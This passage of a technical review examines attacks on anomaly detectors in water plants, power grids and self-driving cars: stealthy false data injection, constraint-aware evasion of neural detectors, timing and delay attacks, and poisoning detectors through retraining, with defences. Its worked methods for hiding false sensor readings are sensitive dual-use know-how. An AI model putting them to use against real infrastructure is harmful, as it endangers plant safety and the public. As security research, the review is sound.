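The attacker must have each false reading ready before the next true one is due. In WADI, which produces readings every second, the autoencoder attack took about 5 milliseconds per step on a laptop. The iterative attack took 0.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so it would probably miss some deadlines.

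Erba and colleagues also tested both attacks on the running WADI testbed, which had 62 sensors and a reading every ten seconds. They repeated five physical attacks from the earlier data set, lasting from 1 to 22 minutes. The detector caught four of them when they were not concealed, and none when either the iterative or the autoencoder attack was used to conceal them. The attacker controlled all the readings, and the researchers simulated the alterations instead of intercepting messages on the network. The test therefore supports the claim that the calculation is fast enough, but provides little evidence about how an intruder would get that access. Five attacks are also a small sample, particularly as the detector missed one even without concealment.

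### Misleading a detector about a sensor that the attacker can't touch

Even if the water company puts LIT-101's readings beyond the attacker's reach, the attacker may still be able to fool a detector that judges each sensor by its neighbours. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) demonstrates this on graph neural networks, which represent the sensors as a network and predict each reading from the recent readings of related sensors. The detector flags an anomaly when the gap between the prediction and the reading is large. An attacker who shifts the neighbours' readings changes the prediction for LIT-101, even though LIT-101's own reading is true. The attacker can cause a false alarm by moving the prediction away from a normal reading, or hide a real problem by moving it towards an abnormal one.

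The BETA attack changes five sensors and shifts each value by no more than a tenth of the sensor's range. Tests of the attack used two detectors, GDN and its successor TopoGDN, with data from SWaT, WADI and a set of air-quality sensors in California. On SWaT, the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), fell from 0.85 to 0.38 for GDN and from 0.88 to 0.44 for TopoGDN. Across the three data sets, the average loss was 0.50 for GDN and 0.36 for TopoGDN.

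Random changes were enough to do much of the damage to GDN. Replacing the readings of five randomly chosen sensors with random values cut its score on SWaT from 0.85 to 0.57 and on the air-quality data from 0.98 to 0.37. Random values lowered TopoGDN's score on SWaT only to 0.80, so most of BETA's effect there comes from its careful choice of sensors and values. The random values could lie anywhere in a sensor's range, which makes them easier to notice than BETA's small shifts.

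BETA requires more access than the autoencoder attack of Erba and colleagues. The attacker has to know which sensors the model links together, query the model to train a surrogate, and see the other sensors' readings before sending their own. Xaviar and Ardakanian assume that the sensors save up their readings and send them in batches at slightly different times, so the attacker can hold back the batches from the hijacked sensors until the others have passed. A plant that sends each reading immediately would leave much less time for this.

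### Delaying and blocking

Holding back a message can also be an attack in itself. Models that take a window of data as input are designed on the assumption that its values are aligned in time. Suppose the tank's level is rising by 10 mm a minute, and an attacker delays LIT-101's readings by 30 seconds while the pump's status arrives on time. The reported level is 5 mm too low, which the sensor's noise may hide. Then the pump starts and the level begins to fall. For the next 30 seconds, the data show the pump running while the level rises, and the model may raise a false alarm.

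This works if the receiving software orders readings by arrival time. If it orders them by the sensor's timestamps, the attacker also has to change those timestamps.

Blocking sensor readings leaves a gap in the data, and the effect depends on how the software handles it. If the software repeats the last value, the detector receives a flat line, which looks normal for a tank at a steady level but odd for one that is filling. If the software discards incomplete windows, the detector produces no score, which may look the same as "no alarm" on an operator's screen.

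#### Cars that combine old and new images

Timing matters even more in self-driving cars, many of which combine camera images with scans from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The two sensors work at different rates, so the software pairs each image with the scan whose timestamp is closest. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, exploit this pairing, which depends on the timestamps and does not check the content. Their attack, DejaVu, gives a genuine but old scan a newer timestamp, so the software pairs it with a later image.

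A car approaching at 20 metres per second moves two metres between frames of a LiDAR that scans ten times a second, so if an attacker delays the LiDAR data by one frame, the scan and the camera image place the car in different positions. In the worst result among several models and data sets, this delay lowered a standard car-detection score by 88.5%. Tracking cars over time depended more on the camera, and delaying the camera data by three frames reduced tracking accuracy by 73%.

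To show how an attacker might get this far, Shahriar and colleagues built a test network with automotive Ethernet. They attacked the clock synchronisation protocol, which has no built-in authentication, and the timestamps from a compromised sensor unit (an endpoint compromise). In a separate simulation with Autoware, a complete open-source driving system, they impersonated a sensor in the messaging software. The simulated car braked for nonexistent objects and collided with actual ones.

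#### Delays that wear out a plant

In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) used message delays to damage a plant slowly. In their testbed, a Siemens PLC controls the mixing of liquids from two tanks in a third. The attacker sits between the PLC and the equipment that connects it to the sensors and valves, so the attack affects both the sensor link and the command link. It delays some messages without changing the content of any. The valves then open and close at slightly wrong times, which wears them out and spoils the mixture.

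Two programs choose the delays by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. One program decides when to act and for how long, and the other picks the messages to hold back. The score rewards disturbance to the process and penalises behaviour that a detector is likely to notice. The researchers trained the programs in a simulation before trying them on the testbed. With the settings for the main experiments, the attack cut the plant's output by 4.1% and increased valve movements by 7.9% in validation runs.

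The team tested five neural-network detectors. Against random delays, their recall ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. Against the stealthier of two learned strategies, it depended heavily on what the attacker knew:

| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Recall of the five detectors |
|---|---|
| None (black-box) | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| Partial (grey-box) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Full (white-box) | 0.001 or less |

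Against the black-box attacker, the detector's recall was 0.70 but its precision was only about 0.51, so nearly half the alarms were false. Some of the drop may have come from changes to the plant's dynamics, noise and sampling rate, which the final tests introduced along with the attack. Unfamiliar conditions can weaken a detector even without an attacker.

Pasikhani and colleagues expect such attacks to work best on processes like blending, dosing and filtration, where small delays can go unnoticed among ordinary variations. In a fast-moving machine or a safety system, a delay of even a few milliseconds could break a timing rule or be easy to notice.

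#### Moving packets across a window's edge

Delays can also fool detectors that monitor network traffic instead of physical readings. These detectors typically divide the traffic into windows and calculate a few statistics for each. In the experiments of Ennaji and colleagues, each window lasts two seconds and the statistics include the number of packets and the average gap between them. Suppose a malicious program sends packets at 0.5, 1.2 and 1.9 seconds, all within the first window. If it sends the last one 0.15 seconds later, the first window contains two packets and the next contains one. This changes the statistics the detector receives, while the traffic still does the same job.

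The attack built on this idea, the Phantom State Attack, requires no queries or recordings of normal traffic. The attacker only needs to control the timing of their own packets and make a reasonable guess at the window length. TANTRA, an earlier attack that Ennaji and colleagues use for comparison, does need recordings. It uses them to learn the timing of a network's normal traffic, then sends malicious packets with the same timing. Its developers reported that it evaded detection 99.99% of the time on average.

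The Phantom State Attack is far less consistent. The researchers tested it with 14 kinds of malicious traffic and three types of detector. For each detector, they measured the share of previously caught malicious windows that now escaped. With shifts of up to one second, this share was 85% to 96% for a slow attack that ties up a server's connections. For ransomware traffic, it was 41% with a neural network but only about 6% with the two detectors based on decision trees. For four other kinds, including scanning and password guessing, it never exceeded 1.4%. The method can only work if the traffic spans several windows and has packets close to their edges.

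Even the high figures may overstate the attack's success. If the attack moves every packet out of a window, the detector has nothing to classify there, and the main success rate counts this as an escape. But the packets have only moved to an adjacent window, where the detector may still catch them.

Larger shifts are also easier to detect. The researchers added four checks for suspicious timing and tested them on one kind of traffic. When shifts were at most 0.1 seconds, 84% of the altered traffic passed all four checks, compared with 34% when shifts were up to one second. Nearly all the detections at the larger setting came from a check that compares each packet's arrival time with its expected time.

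## How far do physical laws, built-in checks and time limit the attacker?

A plant's sensor readings depend on one another. Water that enters a pipe junction has to leave it, so a false flow reading can contradict a true one further along the pipe. Operators use such contradictions to find broken meters. A plausibility check is a fixed rule or statistical test that rejects physically inconsistent readings. Engineers designed most of these checks to catch faults, and an attacker who knows the check can choose false readings that pass it.

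### The residual test

The best-studied check comes from power grids. A control centre collects more readings than it strictly needs and calculates from them the state of the grid, such as the voltage angle at each node. In the simplest model,

$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $z$ holds the $m$ readings, $x$ the $n$ state variables and $e$ the measurement errors. The matrix $H$ gives the readings that each state should produce. The least-squares estimate $\hat{x}$ is the state whose predicted readings $H\hat{x}$ come closest to $z$. The difference $z - H\hat{x}$ is the residual, and the control centre suspects bad data when its length $\|z - H\hat{x}\|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

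A pipe junction is small enough to work through by hand. Meter 1 measures the flow in the main pipe, and meters 2 and 3 measure the flows in its two branches, so meter 1 should equal meter 2 plus meter 3. If the state is the pair of branch flows, then

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Readings of 10, 6 and 4 fit exactly, and the residual is zero.

Suppose an attacker raises only meter 1, by 3. The readings become 13, 6 and 4, and the closest consistent set is 12, 7 and 5. The residual is $(1, -1, -1)$, and its length is $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the test raises an alarm. If the attacker instead changes the readings to 11, 8 and 3, the residual stays at zero although all three readings are false.

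Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to construct such changes for any linear system. They called the method false data injection. The attacker picks the error $c$ that the estimate should contain and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The least-squares formula is

$$\hat{x} = (H^{\top}WH)^{-1}H^{\top}Wz,$$

where $W$ gives accurate meters more weight. With $z + Hc$ in place of $z$, the estimate becomes

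$$\hat{x} + (H^{\top}WH)^{-1}H^{\top}WHc = \hat{x} + c,$$

and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The estimate has moved by exactly $c$, but the residual has not changed, so a lower threshold would not help. In the junction, $c = (2, -1)$ gives $a = (1, 2, -1)$, which changes the readings from 10, 6 and 4 to 11, 8 and 3.

### How many meters does the attacker need?

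At the junction, a change is hidden if $a_1 = a_2 + a_3$. If an attacker controls only meter 1, then $a_2 = a_3 = 0$, so $a_1$ must also be zero and no hidden change is possible. The same is true for an attacker who controls only meter 2 or only meter 3.

An attacker who controls meters 1 and 2 has one direction of change, which is to move both readings by the same amount. The attacker could report 13, 9 and 4, or 110, 106 and 4 if the meters' range allows it. An attacker who controls all three meters can choose $a_2$ and $a_3$ freely and calculate $a_1$ from them, which gives two independent directions.

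In general, $m$ readings of $n$ state variables provide $m - n$ independent checks, and each check removes at most one of the attacker's degrees of freedom. An attacker who controls $k$ meters can therefore change the readings in at least $k - (m - n)$ independent ways without failing a check, when that number is positive. In the journal version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) prove that a hidden attack always exists if $k > m - n$. The junction has one check, so two meters are enough for a hidden attack.

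Extra meters help the defender. If the water company fits a second meter to the main pipe, that meter will still read 10 when the attacker raises meters 1 and 2, and the contradiction will show up in the residual. Protecting the right meters also works. If the readings beyond the attacker's reach are enough to determine the whole state, as any two are at the junction, the attacker can't change any other reading without changing the residual.

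Real meters are noisy, so the threshold can't be zero, and an attacker can make changes that stay below it. If the residual starts at zero, raising meter 1 alone by $d$ gives it a length of $d/\sqrt{3}$. With $\tau = 0.5$, the attacker can add up to about 0.87 without an alarm, which moves the estimated flow in the main pipe by about 0.58. Liu, Ning and Reiter call this a generalised attack. The threshold limits its effect, but doesn't limit changes along a hidden direction.

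They tried both kinds of attack on simulated versions of standard test grids. The largest had 300 buses, or nodes, and 1,122 meters. Its matrix $H$ had 300 columns, so the theorem guarantees a hidden attack only if the attacker controls at least 823 meters. But four well-chosen meters were enough to inject some error into every grid they tested. Each meter responds only to nearby parts of the grid, so most entries of $H$ are zero, and the sparsest column had only four nonzero entries. The attacker needed at most 27 meters to put a chosen error into any one state variable of the 300-bus grid.

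An attacker who can't choose which meters to control does much worse. When the attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters, the chance that a hidden attack existed was about 60% in the 300-bus grid and 10% in the 118-bus grid.

The attacker also has to know $H$, which depends on how the grid is connected and changes with maintenance and equipment failures. Normally only the control centre has this information. For such reasons, Liu, Ning and Reiter concluded that their attacks posed no immediate threat to power grids.

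### Deceiving a detector as well

Since false data of the form $Hc$ pass the residual test, researchers trained neural networks to recognise them by other patterns. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, asked whether an attacker could get past both. ConAML stands for constrained adversarial machine learning, and its attacker works under three constraints:

- *Knowledge.* The attacker has neither the defender's model nor its training data, but has similar data and can train a surrogate. The attacker can read and change only the sensors under their control.
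- *Physics.* The altered readings must satisfy the plant's linear equations and inequalities, which the attacker is assumed to know. A gateway removes readings that break these rules before the model receives them.
- *Time.* The attacker must finish the calculation within one sampling period.

Let $M$ be the readings before the search begins, $C$ the sensors under the attacker's control and $U$ the rest. The attacker looks for a change $\Delta$ that solves

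$$\max_{\Delta_C}\; L\big(f(M + \Delta),\, Y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(M_C + \Delta_C) = \tilde{\Phi}, \quad \Delta_U = 0.$$

Here $f$ is the model, $Y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The matrix $\Phi$ and vector $\tilde{\Phi}$ express the physical rules. Because $M_C$ already satisfies these rules, the condition reduces to $\Phi\Delta_C = 0$. For the junction, $\Phi$ is $(1, -1, -1)$, so the change to meter 1 must equal the sum of the changes to the other two meters. If the rules are inequalities, $\leq$ replaces the equals sign.

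In the grid, the attacker starts with false data $z + a$ that already pass the residual test, then adds a second change $v$ to deceive the neural network. Both $a$ and $v$ have the form $Hc$, so their sum does too, and the data still pass the test. Setting $v = -a$ trivially deceives the network, but it also undoes the attack. Li and colleagues therefore measured the size of the injected error as well as the detection rate.

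#### The search, step by step

Following the gradient of the loss directly would break the physical rules, so the search algorithm keeps the gradient's values for as many readings as the constraints leave free and calculates the others from the constraints. Suppose the gradient at the junction is $(5, 2, -1)$. The algorithm keeps 2 and −1 for the branches and sets the main pipe's value to their sum, 1. The step $(1, 2, -1)$ obeys the rule and increases the loss. The algorithm repeats such steps until it deceives the surrogate or reaches its step limit.

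When the constraints are inequalities, the algorithm first takes an ordinary gradient step. If that step violates a constraint, the algorithm undoes the step and treats the constraint as an equality for the next one.

The model's output also depends on the other sensors, which the attacker may not be able to see. ConAML replaces the missing readings with sets of readings drawn from the attacker's own data. It then searches for one change that deceives the surrogate for a large enough share of these sets.

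### The grid and water tests

The first test used a simulated 39-bus grid with 46 power-flow measurements. Li and colleagues generated about 25,000 records each for the defender and the attacker, half of them containing false data. The defender's neural network classified 98.3% of records correctly, and the attacker's surrogate 97.5%. The attacker controlled 10, 13 or 15 randomly chosen measurements and tried to disguise 1,000 false records in each case.

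The second test used flow-meter data from SWaT, the water-treatment testbed. One rule requires that the flow at FIT-301 not exceed the flow upstream at FIT-201. Another requires FIT-401 and FIT-501 to agree to within 0.0403, and a third requires the flows at four meters to balance to within 0.153. Li and colleagues set these two tolerances at twice the largest difference in the data, and the testbed's managers confirmed the rules. The attacker controlled two, five or all seven of the meters in these rules. The defender's network was 97.2% accurate before the attack.

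The table shows the share of attacks that the defender's network caught under four assumptions about what the attacker knew. All four attackers could change only their own sensors.

| Attacker | Sees all readings | Has the defender's model | Grid: 10, 13, 15 measurements | SWaT: 2, 5, 7 meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Grey-box 1 | Yes | No | 21.1%, 48.9%, 30.0% | 0%, 53.2%, 89.3% |
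| Grey-box 2 | No | Yes | 0%, 5.4%, 8.1% | 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.3% |
| Black-box | No | No | 14.4%, 4.3%, 28.1% | 1.3%, 2.3%, 1.14% |

Even the black-box attacker got most of the false data past the detector. However, "black-box" refers only to the detector. The attacker needs equations derived from $H$ to satisfy the grid's constraints, and so knows a good deal about the plant.

The constraints reduced the damage in the water test. An attacker with full access who ignored them injected errors with a length of 2.85 to 4.31, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for the black-box attacker. In the grid, the black-box attacker's errors were smaller than the full-access attacker's with 10 or 13 measurements but slightly larger with 15. Li and colleagues also tried Erba and colleagues' autoencoder attack, which deceived the grid's neural network every time, though over 90% of its false readings broke the physical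 rules.

### Why more sensors did not always help

In the grid, the detector caught 4.3% of black-box attacks that used 13 measurements but 28.1% of those that used 15. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the physical constraints, which vary between sets of sensors. With a larger set, the attacker may have to satisfy more equations.

An attacker who gains two sensors can leave them alone, so a perfect search would never do worse with the larger set. The results must therefore also reflect the choice of sensors, the false data or the search itself. Li and colleagues chose the measurements at random, so the 15 may not have included the 13. The errors were also much larger with 15 measurements, with a length of 9,079 compared with 4,787 for 13, and larger errors are probably harder to disguise.

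The search also has a weakness that may matter more as constraints accumulate, though this is an inference from the algorithm and the paper does not test it. Suppose the gradient at the junction is $(-5, 2, 1)$. The algorithm keeps 2 and 1 and sets the main pipe to their sum, 3, although lowering the main pipe's value would increase the loss. The loss then changes in proportion to $3(-5) + 2(2) + 1(1) = -10$, so the step makes the false data easier to detect. Projecting the gradient onto the set of allowed changes would avoid this.

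The black-box rates for the water plant were 1.3%, 2.3% and 1.14%. They differ by at most about 12 records in a thousand, so no such explanation is needed.

### Why seeing more sometimes made the attack worse

With seven SWaT meters, the detector caught 89.3% of attacks by the grey-box attacker, who saw every reading, but only 1.14% of attacks by the black-box attacker, who saw just those seven meters' readings. Neither attacker had the defender's model. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference in detection rates.

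A likely cause is when each search stops. The attacker who sees everything stops as soon as the surrogate classifies that one set of readings as normal, perhaps by a small margin. The defender's network has a slightly different boundary between normal and false data, so it may still reject those readings. The black-box attacker has to find a change that works for many possible values of the unseen readings, which pushes the false data further into the region that both networks classify as normal.

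For example, suppose the surrogate accepts any score below 0.50 and the defender's network accepts any score below 0.47. A search that stops at 0.49 deceives only the surrogate. If the search must succeed for a hundred guesses about the other sensors, it might not stop until 0.40, which is low enough to deceive both.

Two other results fit this inference. The attacker who saw everything and also had the defender's real model was caught only 2% of the time, so the problem seems to arise when the attack is transferred from the surrogate to the real model. The black-box attacker's injected errors were about half as large (0.41 compared with 0.84), as one would expect if the search had moved the readings closer to normal. The attacker who saw everything could also have ignored the extra readings and run the black-box search, so the result shows a flaw in one attack method and is no reason to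 let intruders see more of a plant.

### What the time limit rules out

Calculating black-box attacks on the grid took 132 to 210 milliseconds, while the SCADA systems of power grids typically sample every two to four seconds. With seven meters at the water plant, the calculation took 452 milliseconds, nearly half of the one-second interval at which SWaT's historian records data. On the same computer, that calculation would be too slow for a controller that reads its sensors ten times a second. These times do not include the time needed to intercept and replace messages.

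A faster computer solves only part of the problem, because physical laws also connect each reading to earlier ones. Conservation of mass, for example, ties a tank's level to its previous level and the flows since then. This rule is linear, but the previous level has already reached the control room, and the attacker can't change it. Suppose the tank's cross-section is 1.5 square metres and the attacker overstates the inflow by 0.3 cubic metres an hour. The reported level should then climb 3.3 mm a minute faster than the true one. If the attacker doesn't alter the level reading, after half an hour it is 100 mm below the level implied by the reported flows. If they raise the reading by 100 mm all at once, the jump reveals the attack.

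ConAML's networks processed each set of readings separately, so neither test included a rule of this kind. A model that takes a window of readings, or a simple limit on how fast a level may change, would have given the attacker more constraints to satisfy.

### What simulated data and linear rules leave untested

The false readings in the water test were normal readings with random noise added, so the attacker could deceive the detector without having to hide physical damage such as an overflowing tank or a stopped pump. Li and colleagues also used only records from steady operation. When a pump starts or a valve closes, the flows may briefly break the steady-state rules, and an operator who applies them strictly would get false alarms.

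The attacker's data came from the same simulator or plant as the defender's, so the surrogate was unusually good. No messages crossed a real network, and the defender took no countermeasures. *Towards Secure Deep Neural Networks for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Li, 2021) later applied ConAML to detecting road-traffic incidents and found that randomly padding a neural network's input made such attacks less effective.

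Studies in this area usually model the constraints on an attacker as linear. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, describes studies that express a grid's power limits and bad-data checks as linear equations and inequalities. But alternating current (AC) power flow is nonlinear. The linear "DC" model only approximates it, and Liu, Ning and Reiter warned that the model becomes inaccurate for large grids.

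### Nonlinear rules

In a nonlinear system, $z = h(x) + e$, where $h$ is a function instead of a matrix. To move the estimate from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$ and keep the residual the same, the attacker must add

$$a = h(\hat{x} + c) - h(\hat{x}).$$

If a pipe's pressure drop, in suitable units, is the square of its flow, the change an attacker has to make to the pressure reading depends on the current flow. To report a flow of 4 instead of 3, they have to add 1 to the flow reading and 7 to the pressure reading. To report 6 instead of 5, they have to add 1 and 11.

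An attacker who uses a linear approximation to falsify a nonlinear plant's readings introduces an error. If pressure equals the square of flow, the approximation at a flow of 3 has pressure rising six times as fast as flow. For a false flow increase of 0.1, it gives a pressure increase of 0.6 instead of 0.61, and sensor noise may well hide the difference. For a flow increase of 1, it gives 6 instead of 7. The error grows with the square of the change, so small false changes are harder to detect than large ones.

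ConAML's appendix covers one special case, in which the attacker can choose some readings and calculate the rest with known formulas. Li and colleagues left the general case open.

In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015), Liang, Sankar and Kosut designed an attack with the linear model and tested it on a simulated AC grid. An attacker who controlled a suitable part of the grid could overload transmission lines while shifting the reported loads only moderately. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) reduced the need for a model of the grid. Its attacker uses readings taken inside the attacked region by phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly.

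#### Learning the physics from recordings

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) assumes an even more limited attacker, who has no map of the grid, has no access to the detector and sees only the hijacked sensors. The attacker uses past readings from these sensors to estimate roughly how power responds to voltage. A generative network then produces changes that follow these estimates and resemble normal operation.

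They simulated a 300-bus AC grid with sensors at 87 buses and tested the attack on ten machine-learning detectors they had trained on examples of this attack and seven others. They measured its effect by adding up the errors in estimated demand at each bus and dividing by total demand.

| Share of sensors under control | Attacks that evaded the detectors | Error in estimated demand |
|---|---|---|
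| 10% | 82.35% | 16.14% |
| 30% | 87.88% | 19.73% |
| 60% | 88.56% | 22.83% |
| 100% | 78.31% | 30.55% |

On average, 83.45% of the attacks also passed a residual test. Nonlinear equations and untouched neighbouring meters therefore gave little protection, even against an attacker who only approximated the physics. When the attacker controlled every sensor, evasion fell but damage rose, which suggests that the attacker used the extra access to do more harm at a greater risk of detection.

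Adding physics to the detector helped. A simpler attack that followed the gradient of a surrogate model evaded one graph neural network 90% of the time, but only 12% of the time when the same kind of network also received measures of how well the readings fitted the AC equations. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) likewise found that gradient-based changes that fool image classifiers may fail against a grid's detectors because they ignore the physics. The attack by Islam and colleagues still evaded the best physics-informed detector 73.8% of the time. Their experiment used hourly data from a single simulated grid, so it did not test whether an intruder could keep pace with live readings.

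#### Readings that fit too well

*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) shows that generated readings can contain too little noise. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to produce the average reading for a given condition, and averaging removes the random noise of real meters, which makes the residual suspiciously small. On a simulated 118-bus AC grid, the usual measure of the residual had a median of about 355 for genuine readings and 8 to 16 for three generative attacks.

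The standard test raises an alarm only when the residual is too large, and it caught at most 5% of these attacks. Liu, Wu and Liu added a second threshold, so that the test also raises an alarm when the residual is too small. It then caught 89% to 99% of the attacks on two grids, with false alarms on about 4% of untampered readings. The second threshold adds almost no computation, since the control centre already calculates the residual.

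The lower threshold was not tested against attackers who adapt to it. An attacker who knows about it could try adding artificial noise to the generated readings. The original attack by Liu, Ning and Reiter also evades the new test. It adds $Hc$ to real readings and keeps their noise, so the residual is neither too large nor too small.

#### Changing the physics

An operator can also change the physical relationships that the attacker relies on. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) combines a varying pool of neural networks with changes to the grid's physical settings. In simulations, the pool alone detected up to 94.2% of false data designed to deceive both a neural network and the residual test, and the combination detected over 99%.

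In the linear model, new settings replace the matrix $H$ with $H'$. False data built as $Hc$ stay hidden only if they also equal $H'c'$ for some $c'$. Otherwise they leave a residual, and the attacker has to learn the new relationships from fresh recordings before the operator changes them again.

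## What can an attacker do through training data and model updates?

A false reading can do harm long after the controller has acted on it, because the data historian stores it. If the reading raised no alarm, the plant may later train a new model on it as an example of normal operation. Retraining that adapts a model to a worn pump will also adapt it to a sensor whose readings an attacker shifts a little at a time.

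The attack by Kloft and a co-author on a stored average works like this, but it can also make the detector reject true readings. Suppose the detector expects a level of 0 on a normalised scale and raises an alarm when a reading is more than 0.2 away. To make it accept a false level of 0.6, the attacker has to move the expected level to 0.4. A true reading of 0 then sets off the alarm, which would expose the attack before it was ready. An autoencoder can learn to copy both 0 and 0.6, so the attacker can avoid this problem by widening the range of readings the model accepts while making sure it still copies the readings it already handles.

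### Poisoning a detector through one sensor

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) presents two working attacks based on this idea. The attacker controls a sensor such as LIT-101, by reprogramming it or by sending false data over its link to the PLC. The attacker can't reach the network between the PLC and SCADA, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false readings, and every reading that poisons the detector also influences the pumps and valves. Erba and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, could send the detector readings typical of a healthy plant while the PLC received the real ones.

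The attacker knows the detector's weights and its retraining schedule. An attacker who didn't know the schedule could estimate the longest likely gap between retrainings and space out the false data accordingly.

At each time step, the detector takes the largest reconstruction error of any sensor, so a large error from one false sensor isn't averaged out by small errors from the others. It ignores brief spikes, raising an alarm only if the largest error stays above the threshold $\tau$ for a whole window. The plant retrains only on data that raised no alarm.

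Let $Y^a$ be the readings during the planned attack, $D_p$ the poison, $D_{tr}$ the existing training data and $D_{val}$ a set of normal data. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{D_p}\; L(Y^a, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w),$$

$$g(D_p, w^*) \le \tau, \qquad g(D_{val}, w^*) \le \tau.$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly the detector reconstructs the planned attack, and $g$ is the score the detector compares with the threshold. The problem has two levels because the attacker chooses the poison, but the plant's training algorithm determines the weights $w^*$. The attacker has to work out which model the plant would train on a candidate poison in order to judge it. The last two conditions require that neither the poison nor normal operation sets off the alarm.

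The simpler method, interpolation, starts from a normal signal and tests a signal halfway between it and the planned attack. If this raises an alarm, the algorithm shortens the step. Otherwise it adds the new signal to the poisoning data, retrains its copy of the detector and continues from that signal.

The back-gradient method calculates how a small change to the poison would change the trained weights and, through them, the error on the planned attack. To do this, the algorithm runs training in reverse, undoing one weight update at a time and adding up the poison's influence on each. It then adjusts the poison to lower the error. In both methods, if the model starts to raise alarms on normal data, the algorithm adds clean data until the alarms stop.

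### How much poison did the attacks need?

Kravchik and colleagues first ran tests on related sine waves with values between −0.5 and 0.5, and falsified one of them. A raised reading stays within the normal range at the bottom of a wave but goes outside it at the top. At the bottom, the back-gradient method made detectors with windows of 12 to 42 steps accept a false rise of 0.9. Interpolation reached 0.4 to 0.6 with windows of 12 to 32 steps, but did better than the back-gradient method with windows of only two steps. At the top, neither method got beyond 0.5, the limit set by the network's output layer.

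Large attacks could require a lot of data. One false rise of 0.9 took 85 poisoning samples, each two wave periods long, which together were 8.5 times the size of the original training set.

The second test used seven attacks from SWaT that each falsify a tank's level. The table shows how many poisoning samples each method needed with windows of two and 30 time steps. A dash means the method did not succeed within 300 attempts.

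| SWaT attack | Interpolation, 2 steps | Interpolation, 30 steps | Back-gradient, 2 steps | Back-gradient, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: raise LIT-101 by 1 mm a second* | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 7: set LIT-301 dangerously high | 1 | 15 | 1 | 11 |
| 16: lower LIT-301 by 1 mm a second* | 3 | – | 1 | – |
| 31: set LIT-401 low* | 11 | 39 | – | – |
| 32: set LIT-301 dangerously high | 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
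| 33: set LIT-101 high | 2 | 19 | 1 | – |
| 36: set LIT-101 dangerously low | 1 | 32 | 1 | 9 |

*Threshold of 0.1; the others used 0.2.

With short windows, interpolation succeeded against all seven, usually with one or two samples. Hiding the gradual attacks, 3 and 16, took no more than two samples at a threshold of 0.2, even with long windows.

An attack that needs more samples also takes longer, because the experiment retrained the detector after each one. At a plant that retrains weekly, 39 samples would take about nine months. During that time, ordinary changes in the plant could undo some of the poisoning, or an operator could notice the odd readings.

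The SWaT records contain the false levels from the attacks but not the true ones, so Kravchik and colleagues applied similar changes to recordings of normal operation. No PLC responded to the altered levels. In a running plant, a falsely low level might make the PLC let in more water, and the flow meter would show it. Each detector also modelled only three or four of the 51 signals.

Three defences made poisoning harder. Lowering the threshold forced the attacker to take smaller steps, and Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 on the SWaT data without false alarms. Longer windows usually increased the number of samples needed but slightly weakened detection. The F1 score on all SWaT attacks fell from 0.846 with single time steps to 0.828 with windows of 30. The third defence ran two detectors with different window lengths and raised an alarm if either one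 did. For a false rise of 0.5 in the sine waves, interpolation needed eight samples to poison the short-window detector, five for the long-window detector and 62 for the pair.

### Why did an earlier paper find detectors hard to poison?

A year earlier, in *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) had used the same two methods and concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated". They tried ten SWaT attacks and could hide only four, all at reduced size. Adding two related signals to the model stopped three of these. The fourth, a reduced version of attack 31, needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold of 0.2. With the threshold at 0.1, neither method could hide it.

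In the 2021 results, attacks 33 and 36 succeeded against models with the same four signals that had blocked them before.

The two experiments differed in several ways. The earlier one used the recorded attacks, most of which pushed a sensor far outside its normal range. In attack 32, for instance, LIT-301 read 1.814 on a scale where the highest training value was 1. The later experiment started from known true readings and used simulated attacks no larger than the width of the normal range. It also rescaled the data and trained the autoencoder to a lower error.

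Neither paper tests these changes separately, but the size of the attacks is probably the main reason for the difference. In both papers' sine-wave tests, readings within the normal range were easier to hide than those outside it. A fixed limit on each sensor could therefore catch many of the attacks that are hardest to hide by poisoning. The detector would still have to catch false readings that would be normal at another time.

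### Adding attack records to the training store

An attacker who can write to the historian or the training-data link can insert attack records among the normal ones, without having to falsify a sensor for months. Careless data handling can have the same effect, for example if someone exports an attack period without its labels.

Ozbek and colleagues compared how 11 detectors coped with three kinds of contamination in SWaT data:

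- *Random injection* adds randomly chosen attack records to the normal ones.
- *Similarity-targeted injection* adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- *Feature noise* adds random errors to some of the normal records.

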